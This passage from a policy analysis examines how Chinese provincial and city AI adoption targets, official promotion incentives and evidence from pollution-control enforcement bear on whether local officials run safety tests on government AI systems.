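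The city also changed how it evaluates the companies it owns. When a state firm's AI investment counts as research spending, evaluators will add it back to the firm's profit. If a firm would have earned 100 million yuan but spends 10 million on AI research, it reports 90 million and evaluators score it as if it had earned 100 million, so the investment doesn't lower its managers' evaluations. AI safety research could qualify too, but a routine security test before a launch probably wouldn't. This is the plan's clearest link between AI and anyone's evaluation, and it applies to company managers, not to mayors or bureau directors.

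Chongqing's published text has one item devoted to safety. It makes the city's cyberspace office and big data bureau jointly responsible for promoting platforms for testing models and agents, a system of graded management, and standards for safety evaluation. The item has no numerical target or deadline. The executive vice-mayor leads the group that coordinates AI adoption, and the city's planning commission runs the group's office. Chongqing also promised to select and publicise AI uses that work well, but did not promise to publicise bureaus that find faults in time. The text is abridged, so the city may have left out rules on evaluating officials.

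Chongqing's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July 2026, gives safety a much stronger position. Of its 13 indicators, 11 are "expected" and two are "binding", labels that China's national five-year plans have used since 2006. Governments rely largely on the market to meet expected targets but take responsibility themselves for binding ones. Both of Chongqing's binding indicators concern safety. Illegal content may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what a model generates must pass a check. The goal of 90% adoption by 2030 is an expected target.

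On paper, safety outranks adoption in Chongqing, which is evidence against the view that local governments set numerical targets only for growth. But the 90% pass mark is the same as in the national standard for CAC filing, so companies that offer a chatbot to the public already have to meet it. Both safety indicators also cover only content. A hospital chatbot that never produces illegal content could score 100% and still show one patient another patient's records. The city gives no 2025 figure for either indicator and doesn't specify whose models they cover. A note under the table describes all 13 indicators as guidance and policy reference, which suggests that "binding" is weaker here than usual.

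Chongqing's target is a 70% adoption rate by the end of December 2026, but the rate has no definition or 2025 figure, so nobody outside the government will be able to tell whether the city met it. The city also still has to build the system that will monitor its main AI indicators.

The plan's safety chapter is more specific than the December item, but it adds no further numbers. Chongqing wants strict entry rules for high-risk uses and a lenient approach to low-risk ones. It also wants to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents and to build an emergency cut-off. A chatbot that reads patient records ought to count as high-risk. If the city classifies it that way and enforces the entry rule, the health bureau in the earlier example would have to run its test.

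### Other provinces, and why targets grow on the way down

Hunan, a province in central China, issued *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (Hunan Provincial People's Government, 2025) two months after the State Council's opinion. The plan set adoption goals of more than 75% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also set goals of about 50 industry-specific models and about 200 typical uses of AI by 2027.

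The table counts numerical goals. An adoption goal is a target for the share of users or the number of AI projects or sites. The count excludes goals for computing power, datasets and companies.

| Document | Adoption goals with a number | Safety goals with a number |
|---|---|---|
| State Council opinion, August 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Hunan plan, October 2025 (opening list of goals) | 3 | 0 |
| Chongqing action plan, December 2025 | 2 | 0 |
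| Chongqing five-year plan, July 2026 | 9 | 2, both binding |

Seven of the nine adoption goals in Chongqing's newer plan are outside its main table. The city wants 180 AI sites: 50 factories, 50 schools, 30 hospitals, 20 markets, 15 care homes, ten rehabilitation centres and five farms. A district leader can count new AI hospitals and hold opening ceremonies for them, but can't do the same with a pass rate.

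The sample is small and lopsided. Chongqing and Hunan both set precise numerical targets for adoption soon after the State Council did, and governments that do so are probably keener on AI than most. The sample shows that higher adoption targets and safety duties without numerical targets can occur together, but not how common this is across all 31 provinces.

Evidence from the provinces as a whole is thinner. According to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), "artificial intelligence" appears more than 1,400 times in the provinces' latest five-year plans, or about 45 times per province. The article reports that 27 provinces plan to build high-quality datasets and 23 want to expand or improve computing infrastructure, but it doesn't count safety measures. It mentions one binding target, in Ningxia and Chongqing, which require new computing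 centres to get at least 80% of their power from renewable sources. Beijing had already set that share for the national computing hubs. Chongqing's pass mark for AI content also has a national origin, so provinces may be most willing to accept binding numbers that the central government has already worked out. If so, Beijing could get many provinces to adopt a testing target by publishing one, but a general call for safety would not give them a number to adopt.

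Hunan added five points to the national goal for 2027 and Chongqing added ten. Setting a higher or earlier target than the one received from the level above is called target top-up. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu, Weng and Zhou, 2019) found that economic growth targets rose at each lower level of government, and explained the pattern with a model of a tournament that takes place at several levels at once. In the model, provincial leaders compete with each other and depend on their cities for results, so they ask the cities for more than they have promised Beijing. The cities then do the same to their counties.

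The model partly fits AI adoption. If the province, city and county each add five points to the national goal of 70%, the county ends up with a target of 85%. But an adoption rate can't exceed 100%, so local governments have less room to add points as the national goal rises. Hunan and Chongqing both have a 90% target for 2030, the same as the national goal. Governments that want to stand out then have to promise an earlier date or set a target for something else, such as the number of AI hospitals. An earlier date is worse for safety because it leaves less time for testing.

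Top-up is also easier for AI targets than for growth targets. National statisticians can check a province's growth figures, but a county that measures its own adoption can meet an 85% target by opening enough accounts. This might protect safety a little, since a county that can reach its target on paper has less reason to rush a risky system into use.

### What researchers found in the texts

Two text analyses cover many more documents, but neither includes the AI Plus plans. In *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026), Zang, Ding and Li examined 75 national and provincial policies issued up to December 2024 and sorted 1,008 passages by goal.

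| Goal | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 277 | 27.5% |
| Society, including public services | 269 | 26.7% |
| Culture and ethics | 160 | 15.9% |
| National security | 153 | 15.2% |
| Environment | 149 | 14.8% |

The conclusion that national security lacked focus isn't a measure of attention to AI safety, because the category includes national competitiveness and the use of AI for security. Yunnan, for example, wants smart security products for criminal investigation, so a passage about security can be a call for more AI. Concerns about ethical and safety hazards fall under a separate category, culture and ethics. Together the two categories make up 31% of the passages, so these subjects were not neglected.

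Zang and colleagues also sorted the passages by the tools that governments planned to use, and here the gap is much wider. Only 43 passages, or about 4%, were about laws and regulation, compared with 129 on infrastructure, 106 on funding and 86 on pilots and demonstrations. Governments mentioned risk fairly often but seldom proposed rules to deal with it. One coder sorted the passages, later repeated part of the work, and agreed with the earlier choices more than 80% of the time. That shows some consistency, but another person might have drawn the categories differently.

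They recommended that poorer provinces in the north-west and north-east also evaluate officials on how far AI has helped traditional industries. This would add another adoption indicator to officials' scores, and they proposed no matching indicator for security.

In *中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究* (2025), Zhao used software to measure how often pairs of ideas appeared in the same sentence in 84 local AI policies issued up to August 2023. A score of 0.15 means that 15% of the sentences containing at least one of the two ideas contained both. Companies and technological leadership scored between 0.13 and 0.15 in every region, while companies and ethical safety scored between 0.03 and 0.05. Government and ethical safety scored 0.03 at most, and zero in central China. Zhao found that technological leadership was the main goal in every region and that central provinces relatively neglected ethics and safety.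 These scores are a crude guide to priorities, because a single strict clause can matter more than many mentions of leadership.

Both analyses show the same order of priorities as the plans, with growth well ahead. They cover the years before the State Council set its 70% adoption target, so local governments already favored growth before then.

### An 80% nobody has explained

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (1 December 2026) cites data from the NDRC, China's planning commission, that put the overall "penetration rate" of AI in key industries at more than 80%. The article does not define the rate or the industries.

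Suppose a key industry has 100 factories, of which 85 use AI, perhaps only for a chatbot in the sales office, 30 use it in production, and 10 let agents control equipment. Its penetration rate could be 85%, 30% or 10%, depending on which uses count. If the commission counts only large companies, the figure will be higher, because they can usually afford AI sooner. A figure above 80% is most plausible if any use of AI counts.

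The commission's figure covers industries, while the State Council's 70% goal covers smart devices and agents, so the figure doesn't show that China has already passed the goal. It also doesn't show whether anyone tested the systems. A factory that installs an AI tool adds one to the count whether it tested the tool carefully or not at all.

Still, an official figure of 80% can put pressure on lower-level governments. A city that reports 60% by a stricter measure looks slow, and the easiest way to raise its figure is to loosen the definition. In the same article, the economist Zhu Keli argued that education, healthcare and public governance should adopt AI steadily and not rush. Local governments deploy AI themselves in these fields, so a figure for industry is a poor benchmark there.

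### Do good numbers bring promotion?

A target affects an official's behaviour most when meeting it helps the official's career. The best evidence concerns economic growth. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's term had a stronger effect than growth in a single year.

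Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They studied how members of the Party's Central Committee, its top few hundred officials, ranked from 1982 to 2002, and found no evidence that strong growth earned a higher rank at any of the Party congresses. Ties to senior leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all helped.

*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) helps to reconcile these findings. It compares provinces, prefectures and counties, and finds that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels than at higher ones. One explanation is that top leaders care more about loyalty when they choose people who could become their rivals. County heads pose no such threat, so they can be chosen for competence.

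The officials who decide whether to test a chatbot work mostly at the lower levels of government, where results seem to count most in evaluations. This favours the view that local pressure to adopt AI outweighs central safety requirements.

Other evidence suggests that officials gain less from AI adoption. Researchers disagree about how much economic growth helps officials' careers, even though every level of government has measured it for decades. AI adoption is a newer goal with no agreed measure, and it is at most one of many items in an evaluation. If superiors look at an official's whole term, as Li and Zhou found, one hurried launch before the year-end evaluation helps less than it seems to. If revenue matters, an AI company that pays taxes is worth more to a mayor than a chatbot in a clinic. All three studies also use data from before Xi took power, and evaluators have since given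 less weight to growth. They may now give more weight to other results or to loyalty.

### When safety itself became a number

One obvious reform is to set a numerical target for AI safety too. The closest precedent is China's use of "death ceilings" for accidents, which Fisman and Wang (2017) studied in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*. From 2004 the central government gave each province annual ceilings on deaths from different types of accident, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion.

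Fisman and Wang compared reported deaths with the ceilings. If a province has a ceiling of 200 road deaths, a year with 201 deaths should be about as common as a year with 199, because officials can make roads safer but can't control accidents precisely. Instead, reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and much more rarely just above it. The same break appeared in every category of accident. This suggests that officials manipulated the reports. Some may have made a real effort late in the year, for example by closing mines in December, but that is unlikely to stop the count so neatly at the ceiling.

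There was also evidence of real improvement. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive on to city officials, so that accidents affected their careers as well. This suggests that a safety target works better when it reaches the people who run inspections. It isn't conclusive, because these city officials also had more reason to hide deaths.

Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials reported a few extra deaths to keep the next year's ceiling high. The programme could also have discouraged progress in this way, because each year's deaths helped to determine the next year's ceiling. A province that cut deaths from 200 to 150 could expect a stricter limit.

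The main lesson for AI is that a ceiling on incidents would invite more concealment than a ceiling on deaths, because AI failures often leave much less evidence. Officials still seem to have hidden some deaths, even though a death leaves a body, a family and usually a hospital record. A ceiling on AI incidents could even lead a bureau to keep worse logs, since unrecorded incidents wouldn't be counted.

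Counting tests has a different weakness, because a binding pass rate like Chongqing's 90% will probably produce many scores of 90% or 91%, especially if the developer chooses the questions. Officials could reduce this problem by having an outside laboratory choose the questions and report the score directly to the province. A more useful target for the hospital chatbot would be the share of government systems that such a laboratory tests before launch. A bureau could still try to influence the laboratory, but persuading someone there would be harder than filling in a form.

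Even a flawed number may be better than none, though. The ceilings on accidental deaths made those deaths matter to the people who decide on promotions, and deaths seem to have fallen partly for that reason. The AI safety item in Chongqing's December plan included no number for them to ask about.

### The 2026 campaign on performance

In 2026 the Party ran a campaign to teach officials the "correct view of performance", targeting habits that could lead a mayor to rush an AI launch. At a July meeting, Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, linked the campaign to the drive against pointless formalities, according to Xinhua. The meeting also called for more education of leading officials after the current reshuffles. In late August the Party school's newspaper, Study Times, published Xi's instruction to improve "differentiated" evaluation and promote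 officials who achieve real results.

Under differentiated evaluation, different places and offices have different targets. Jiangsu has used this approach since 2022, according to a PLA Daily commentary from July. The province divides its cities into three groups, giving innovation more weight in rich cities such as Nanjing and Suzhou, and green and shared development more weight in poorer ones such as Huai'an and Yancheng. If AI adoption counts as innovation, launching an AI system helps an official's evaluation more in Suzhou than in Yancheng. Suzhou probably also has more people who can test the system.

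Evaluators have also cut the number of targets. Gansu, a poor north-western province, reduced its evaluations of cities from 69 to 11 and their detailed indicators from 2,556 to 451 (People's Daily, *甘肃持续优化干部考核评价体系*, 2026). Its separate index of high-quality development shrank from 92 indicators to 57. It still covers work safety and debt risks, and some indicators can only deduct points, which stops a city from making up for a safety failure with growth. The article doesn't mention an indicator for AI.

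Shorter evaluation lists help officials who used to spend December preparing files, but they make it harder to add AI safety. In Gansu, each provincial department may evaluate lower levels only once a year. One street office in Chongqing is evaluated only on its listed duties. If AI testing isn't on such a list, nobody may score it. The same limit applies to AI adoption, although adoption can also earn points indirectly through investment or innovation.

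The most promising reform for safety is in Tongchuan, a city in Shaanxi province. According to *铜川以考核“硬标尺”量准政绩“真成色”* (2026), from the province's official news site, Tongchuan cut the indicators for its counties by more than 90%. It gave more weight to what it calls hidden achievements, such as better living conditions, environmental protection and risk prevention. Some indicators now run for three to five years, and leaders still get credit for projects that succeed after they leave.

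A security test that prevents a leak is a good example of a hidden achievement. Under Tongchuan's rules, a health director might in principle get credit for three years without an incident. But risk prevention in local government usually means preventing debt, accidents and unrest, and the news report gives no example involving AI. The rule also lets leaders keep getting credit for their successes after they change posts. If it also held them responsible for their failures, a director could no longer escape blame by moving before a leak came to light, which would raise *p*, the chance of being caught.

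One published guide scores officials on AI safety. A Renmin University team designed it for Qiandongnan, a prefecture in the south-western province of Guizhou, and released it in August 2026. According to Cover News, safety and responsibility is one of its four dimensions, along with understanding, using and developing AI. The team found that awareness of security was ahead of the ability to use AI. However, the guide measures staff skills, not whether their systems are safe, and it draws partly on usage data from their office software. If superiors attached rewards to the scores, staff could raise part of theirs by using AI more often.

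### What the scoring sheets are worth

The fullest public account of Chongqing's evaluations is another People's Daily article, *重庆用好考核指挥棒* (2026). The city sorts the leadership teams it manages into 14 groups and compares them only with similar teams. The top 30% of city departments get 5% larger year-end bonuses, and the bottom 10% get 5% smaller ones. Ten districts and counties, mostly in ecologically important areas, no longer have to meet targets for growth, investment or revenue. Officials who fake statistics face a veto.

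That veto could deter a bureau from inventing adoption figures, but not from choosing a generous definition of adoption, because nobody has set a correct one. It may not cover false test reports either, since they probably don't count as statistics.

The best figure on careers comes from Fengdu, a county in Chongqing. Last year, county departments whose leadership teams were rated excellent had 4.8 times as many promotions per team as other departments. Among promoted officials, 86% had received an excellent individual rating in the previous three years. The 4.8 ratio probably overstates the effect of a rating by itself, because strong officials may earn both good ratings and promotions, and the county may send its favourites to important departments. It is still useful for a rough upper estimate of *G*, the career gain from adopting AI faster.

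Suppose an official in an ordinary Fengdu team has a 5% chance of promotion each year, so one in a team rated excellent has a 24% chance, 19 percentage points higher. If launching a chatbot on time raises the team's chance of an excellent rating from 30% to 35%, the director's chance of promotion rises by 5% of 19 points, or about one point. Now suppose a director caught without a security test loses two years of promotion chances. At an average of about 10.7% a year, that is a loss of about 21 points.

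| How much the launch raises the chance of an excellent rating | *G*, in points of promotion chance | Skipping the test pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 1% |
| 5 points | 1 | 4% |
| 40 points | 7.6 | 36% |

The 5% starting figure is invented, but changing it wouldn't affect the last column, because the gain and the loss would change in the same proportion. The estimates of what a launch adds to the rating are also invented, and the result depends heavily on them. No public scoring sheet shows how many points Chongqing gives for AI adoption, or whether it gives any.

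In the middle row, a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to make the director run the test, compared with 10% in the earlier invented example, which had 4 points to gain and 40 to lose. So adoption targets probably don't put overwhelming pressure on officials unless their team is close to a cutoff. A director whose team is just outside the top group could behave very differently, because one more achievement could move the whole team up. Fisman and Wang found the same kind of pressure near a cutoff for reported deaths.

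Besides the score, national pilot titles, new companies and a superior's favour could push *G* well above its value in the middle row, particularly before the 2027 Party congress. The penalty could also be far smaller than two lost years. If the only consequence of skipping an advisory test is an order to run it later, *L* is close to zero, and even a small gain makes skipping worthwhile.

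## Can Beijing see and punish a skipped rule? Evidence from pollution control

The Chongqing figures gave a rough value for *G*, the career gain from launching an AI system on time, but very little evidence about *p*, the chance of being caught while in post, or *L*, the penalty. Pollution control is the best place to estimate both. For decades, Beijing told local officials to cut pollution while rewarding them mainly for growth. Economists can check those officials' reports against satellite data, weather records and automatic monitors, and nobody has comparable data for AI yet.

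### From scientific instruments to inspection teams

In the 1990s a mayor risked little by letting a factory pollute a river. The central government ranked major cities on their environment but gave priority to growth. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) reports that the five-year plan for 1996–2000 had no explicit goals for emissions or water readings, and that the national water monitoring stations served mostly scientific purposes.

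This changed after 2003, when Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began to stress balanced development. The environment ministry set water quality targets for every state-controlled station and started publishing the readings. Provincial governors signed contracts with Beijing to cut emissions, then passed the targets down to cities and counties, where meeting them counted towards officials' promotion. Officials responded partly by falsifying numbers, and most of Beijing's later reforms were meant to stop this.

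| Period | What Beijing changed | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 2003 | Linked water readings to promotion | Higher *L* |
| Late 2005 | Made sulphur dioxide the main criterion for city leaders | Higher *L* |
| 2006 | Opened eleven regional inspection centres | Higher *p* |
| From 2013 | Replaced manual air readings with automatic ones | Higher *p* |
| 2015–2017 | Sent inspection teams to every province | Higher *p* and *L*, for about a month at a time |
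| From 2016 | Gave air monitoring stations to private operators, and moved county environmental offices under the city | Higher *p*, through less collusion |

### What officials gave up for a career target

The best evidence that local officials will sacrifice growth to meet a central goal comes from *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats* (Chen, Li and Lu, 2018). In late 2005 the central government made cutting sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain, the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. The goals were stricter for cities in the Two Control Zones, areas that Beijing had already singled out for acid rain or sulphur pollution. Chen, Li and Lu compared changes in these cities after 2005 with changes in other cities. They found that the new criterion significantly reduced sulphur dioxide emissions and also reduced economic growth.

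This supports the view that central rules hold. Growth had been the country's most important hard target, and city leaders gave up some of it because Beijing had raised the penalty for failing on pollution. An AI safety duty could presumably displace adoption in the same way if Beijing ranked it first. It currently ranks much lower. The State Council's opinion sets no numerical target for it, and it isn't known to appear on most scoring sheets.

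Even a target this strong improves only what it covers. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, finds that regulators on the Yangtze concentrated on chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water. Local officials then had little reason to cut untargeted but more harmful pollutants, such as petroleum. Uneven rules also pushed polluting industry upstream, where its pollution did more damage to the places below. Chongqing's binding pass rate covers only AI content, so it could similarly give officials little reason to address other AI risks.

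Officials also tend to ease off once they have met a target. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) used daily air readings from Chinese cities and found that air quality deteriorated significantly once a city was certain to meet its yearly target. Suppose a city needs 300 clean days and reaches that number on 20 November. Its factories can then run hard for the last six weeks of the year without lowering the mayor's score. But air quality improved once a city was certain to miss its target, perhaps because its leaders wanted to limit the blame. The improvement was weaker where the pressure for growth was greater.

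### Readings just below the line

A target is only as good as the reading behind it. From 2001 to 2010, cities measured their own air, and their leaders' evaluations included the number of "blue-sky days", when the official pollution index was below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe how a city with automated monitoring earned points in the 2006–2010 assessment. If *b* is the share of blue-sky days in a year, the score was:

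20 × (*b* − 30%) ÷ 55%

A city scored nothing if fewer than 30% of the year's days were blue-sky days, and the full 20 points if more than 85% were, or about 310 days. Each extra blue-sky day between those limits added about 0.1 points. A day just under the pollution cut-off counted as much as a perfectly clear one, while a day just over it counted for nothing. Cities therefore had an incentive to slightly underreport pollution on days just over the cut-off.

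Ghanem and Zhang checked confidential daily data from 113 cities for a break at the cut-off. As with the ceilings on accidental deaths, a break points to false reporting, because officials can't control the weather well enough to keep readings just below the cut-off every time. About half of the cities had a suspicious break in their readings for PM10, the coarse dust and soot that decided most cities' scores. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, had no such break. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

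The suspicious readings came mostly on days with high visibility and little wind, when the sky looks clear and residents are therefore less likely to doubt a good number. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive, since they had no independent measurements for most cities. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year, which would be between 11 and 47 days in a year with 280 of them.

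A test that looks for a break at the cut-off can't detect a city that lowers all its readings. Automatic monitors made a better test possible, because cities switched to them on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump points to earlier under-reporting. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the monitors were right, the old readings had left out about a quarter of the true level.

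Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation. Residents had apparently believed the old figures and taken too few precautions. An AI system with a false test report could do similar harm, because doctors would trust it more than an untested one.

Many cities under-reported pollution for years, so their officials must have thought *p* was low. Beijing needed automatic monitors to raise *p*, even though people can see and smell pollution.

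### How cities won back the monitors

Automation made cheating harder but did not end it. Local staff sprayed water near the sensors to clear the air around them. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings fell too low to be believable.

In 2016 the environment ministry responded by taking the stations away from the cities. It chose six private firms by tender to run nearly all of the 1,497 national stations and paid them itself. Each firm received two groups of cities scattered across several provinces, which was supposed to stop it from getting close to any one local government.

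The cities still built ties with the firms that ran their monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined the contracts that cities signed for other goods and services. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its own monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The rise occurred only in cities whose leader was under 58, and so far enough from retirement to be promoted at the next National People's Congress.

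Reported pollution fell after a city signed one of these contracts, but pollution measured by satellite did not. Local regulators also punished fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, while penalties for noise and water pollution didn't change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed such contracts. Satellites are less precise than ground stations, and nobody has seen an explicit deal. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason why only the ambitious leaders bought more from their monitors.

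These results weaken the case for outside laboratories as a check on government AI, at least if the laboratories may sell other services to the cities they test. Banning such sales is the obvious remedy, but Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban might have discouraged the pollution firms from bidding, and China may not have many laboratories able to test an AI system. AI testing also starts with less independence. Under the graded protection scheme for network security, a bureau chooses and pays the company that tests its system, an arrangement the environment ministry tried to prevent in pollution control.

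### Enforcing where the sensor is

Officials who can't change a reading may clean up only what the sensor can detect. A water station detects pollution from factories just upstream but not from those just downstream, so He, Wang and Zhang compared similar firms on either side of each station.

Polluting firms just upstream of a monitoring station discharged over 57% less organic pollution than those just downstream. Their productivity was over 24% lower, because they had to buy equipment that cleaned water but produced nothing to sell. Only firms within a few kilometres upstream were affected, since pollution from farther away disperses before it reaches the station. The upstream firms also paid higher emission fees, although they polluted less.

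Several details suggest that career incentives caused the gap. It appeared only after 2003, when readings began to count towards promotion, and only in polluting industries. Cities whose leaders still had promotion prospects accounted for most of it. The gap was also larger at automated stations, probably because officials with a manual station could alter the readings. Preventing this manipulation therefore produced real enforcement, but only near the stations.

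Water-quality readings nationwide improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. The rivers themselves probably improved less, because officials tried hardest to cut pollution where monitoring stations would detect it. He and colleagues estimate that the regulation cost more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007.

For AI, inspectors take the place of pollution sensors and can check only the systems they can reach, so a city has more reason to test its public chatbot than the staff version that reads the same hospital records.

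### When the inspectors go home

From December 2015 to late 2017, Beijing sent inspection teams to all 31 provinces. Each team stayed for about a month, visited factories unannounced and took complaints from the public. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu 2020) reports that inspectors looked into more than 135,000 complaints and punished over 29,000 companies, with fines totaling 1.4 billion yuan, or roughly 48,000 yuan per company. The authorities also detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

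Karplus and Wu tracked sulphur dioxide at the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, comparing plants in provinces under inspection with similar plants elsewhere. They first estimated that pollution fell by 25–27% during an inspection. Wu later estimated a fall of 35–39% in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* (2023). Pollution then returned to its earlier level in both versions, within two to three months in the first.

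The speed of both changes suggests that the plants could already run cleanly. Most of them reduce sulphur dioxide with a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. By one estimate, running it costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. A manager could turn the scrubber on when the team arrived and turn it off to save money when the team left.

Plants that answered to the central government were the fastest to resume polluting, because the city's environmental office couldn't easily discipline a firm that outranked the city. AI oversight has the same problem with provincial hospitals, since a city's cyberspace office has little authority over them.

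The monitors were automatic by then, and officials in Beijing could read them. Karplus and Wu ask why pollution returned even though the centre could presumably see it. A local official's chance of being caught depends on both whether evidence exists and whether someone acts on it. A regulator with thousands of readings and few staff may ignore a bad one until the next campaign.

Other studies disagree about the details. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* covers 285 cities and finds that sulphur dioxide and PM10 did not rebound, although the gains in overall air quality didn't last. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* finds no significant fall in sulphur dioxide, only reductions in PM10, finer particles and carbon monoxide. It notes that these were the pollutants the centre assessed most closely. The results may differ partly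 because one study measured whole cities and another measured the areas around power plants. None of these studies found a broad, lasting improvement.

Local officials can also clean the air for a particular week. BIV's *How China's quick blue sky fixes make pollution worse* reports on a study of 189 cities during their annual political meetings. The pollution index was 4.8% lower than usual during the meetings, which last about five days, and 8.2% higher in the five days afterwards. Over the ten days, the air was slightly worse than usual.

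Repeating the inspections two years later had less effect, because plants had learned how serious the campaign was. Wu found that direct central attention to the firms that outranked their cities may have prolonged the effect. Residents complained about everything from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters, and did not single out the plants that had polluted most. Patients would find it even harder to identify a clinic that had skipped a test.

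### A rough estimate of *p* and *L*

Inspectors punished 18,000 officials over the two years, or between five and six for each of China's roughly 3,200 prefecture- and county-level units. As a crude estimate, if each unit had 100 officials with some responsibility for pollution, each official had about a 6% chance of punishment. If half of the officials were negligent and inspectors punished only those, a negligent official's chance was about 11%.

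On the Chongqing figures, if skipping a test raises an official's chance of promotion by one percentage point, the official is better off running it when the chance of getting caught, *p*, is above about 4%. This assumes that an official who is caught loses two years of promotion chances. At 11%, running the test is the better choice, which fits the sharp fall in pollution during the inspections.

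But "held accountable" can mean anything from criticism to prosecution. If the usual penalty was a reprimand that took away half a year of promotion chances, *L* drops from about 21 points to about 5, and officials gain by skipping the rule whenever *p* is below 18%. An 11% chance of being caught is then too low to deter them. The number of officials with pollution duties and the share who were negligent are both guesses, but the result depends even more on the size of the penalty.

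These were also unusually favourable conditions for enforcement. Xi had made pollution a personal priority, the teams included Party personnel officials, and they visited every province. Beijing has done nothing on that scale to check whether government offices test their AI. For a hospital's internal assistant, *p* is probably well below 6%.

### Moving the office out of reach

Beijing also tried changing whom local environmental regulators answer to. Dialogue Earth traces the idea to a 2002 trial in Shaanxi that put environmental bureaus from the city level down under vertical management. Enforcement in the counties improved, but county governments resented losing the budgets that went with the bureaus. The eleven regional centres that opened in 2006 copied the regional offices of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

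The larger reform began in 2016. County environmental offices became branches of the city bureau, which took control of their funding, their staffing and their officials' careers. A county leader could no longer stop an inspection by threatening the inspector's job. Provinces made the change at different times, so *Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources* could compare places before and after it. The paper traces the fall in air pollution to weaker local protectionism. The reform was also supposed to give inspectors more money and staff, but administrative obstacles hindered this.

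Xu et al., in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, studied monthly data from 2014 to 2020 and found that the reform also significantly reduced manipulation of official numbers. The effect was smaller where economic growth targets worked against it and larger where the public cared more about the environment. Cities could still influence the private firms that ran the air monitors, because the reform moved the enforcement offices but not those firms.

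Vertical management would probably help AI safety less than it helped the environment if Beijing copied that design. Putting county cyberspace offices under the city would protect them from a county head. But in the hospital example, the chatbot belongs to the city's own health bureau, and its leaders want it launched. To be independent of the city, the inspector would have to answer to the province or to Beijing, and the province has its own adoption target.

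### Closing everything

When ordinary enforcement fails, Beijing sometimes orders cruder measures. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production, and at midnight it cut off power to an entire industrial park. Some of the factories had passed their inspections. Over the following weeks the city told another 412 factories to reduce output.

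Denise van der Kamp calls this "blunt force" regulation in *Clean Air at What Cost?*. Fine-particle pollution in Linyi fell by 25% between January and May. A senior local official estimated that the measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. The city lifted the ban after several months because of the debt. Linyi was an extreme case of a common practice. Between 2010 and 2015, governments forced thousands of factories to halt or cut production in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities.

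Van der Kamp explains the shutdowns as a way to control officials more than factories. To check a shutdown, Beijing only needs to know whether the factories are closed, whereas checking that a city is enforcing emission limits properly requires knowing what each factory emits and what each inspector did about it. A blanket order therefore raises *p* sharply for any official who disobeys. The effect wears off when the order ends, as factories reopen and regulators go back to protecting them.

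Shutdowns also help officials avoid blame. In an interview with Goron (2023) about the book, van der Kamp recalled a local official explaining that when monitoring catches a single polluter, somebody asks which bureaucrat failed to stop it, but nobody asks when every factory closes. Firms that had paid to comply lose as much in a shutdown as those that hadn't, so they have less reason to pay next time.

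In 2017 Beijing wanted more than 3 million households in the north to replace coal heating with gas or electricity. To meet that target, some local governments took away coal stoves or banned coal before the new heating worked, and gas then ran short that winter. In Quyang, a county in Hebei, some primary schools held lessons outdoors in the sun because the classrooms were colder. In early December the environment ministry told 28 cities to let places that hadn't finished the conversion burn coal.

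Superiors had counted converted households and coal use, but no one had counted cold classrooms until journalists reported on them. Beijing reversed course within weeks because the harm was easy to see. A blanket ban on AI agents would do less visible harm, which newspapers would not report, so an unnecessary ban could last longer than the coal ban did. A bureau that had tested its agents carefully would also learn that testing did not exempt it from the ban.

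### Which AI duties an outsider can check

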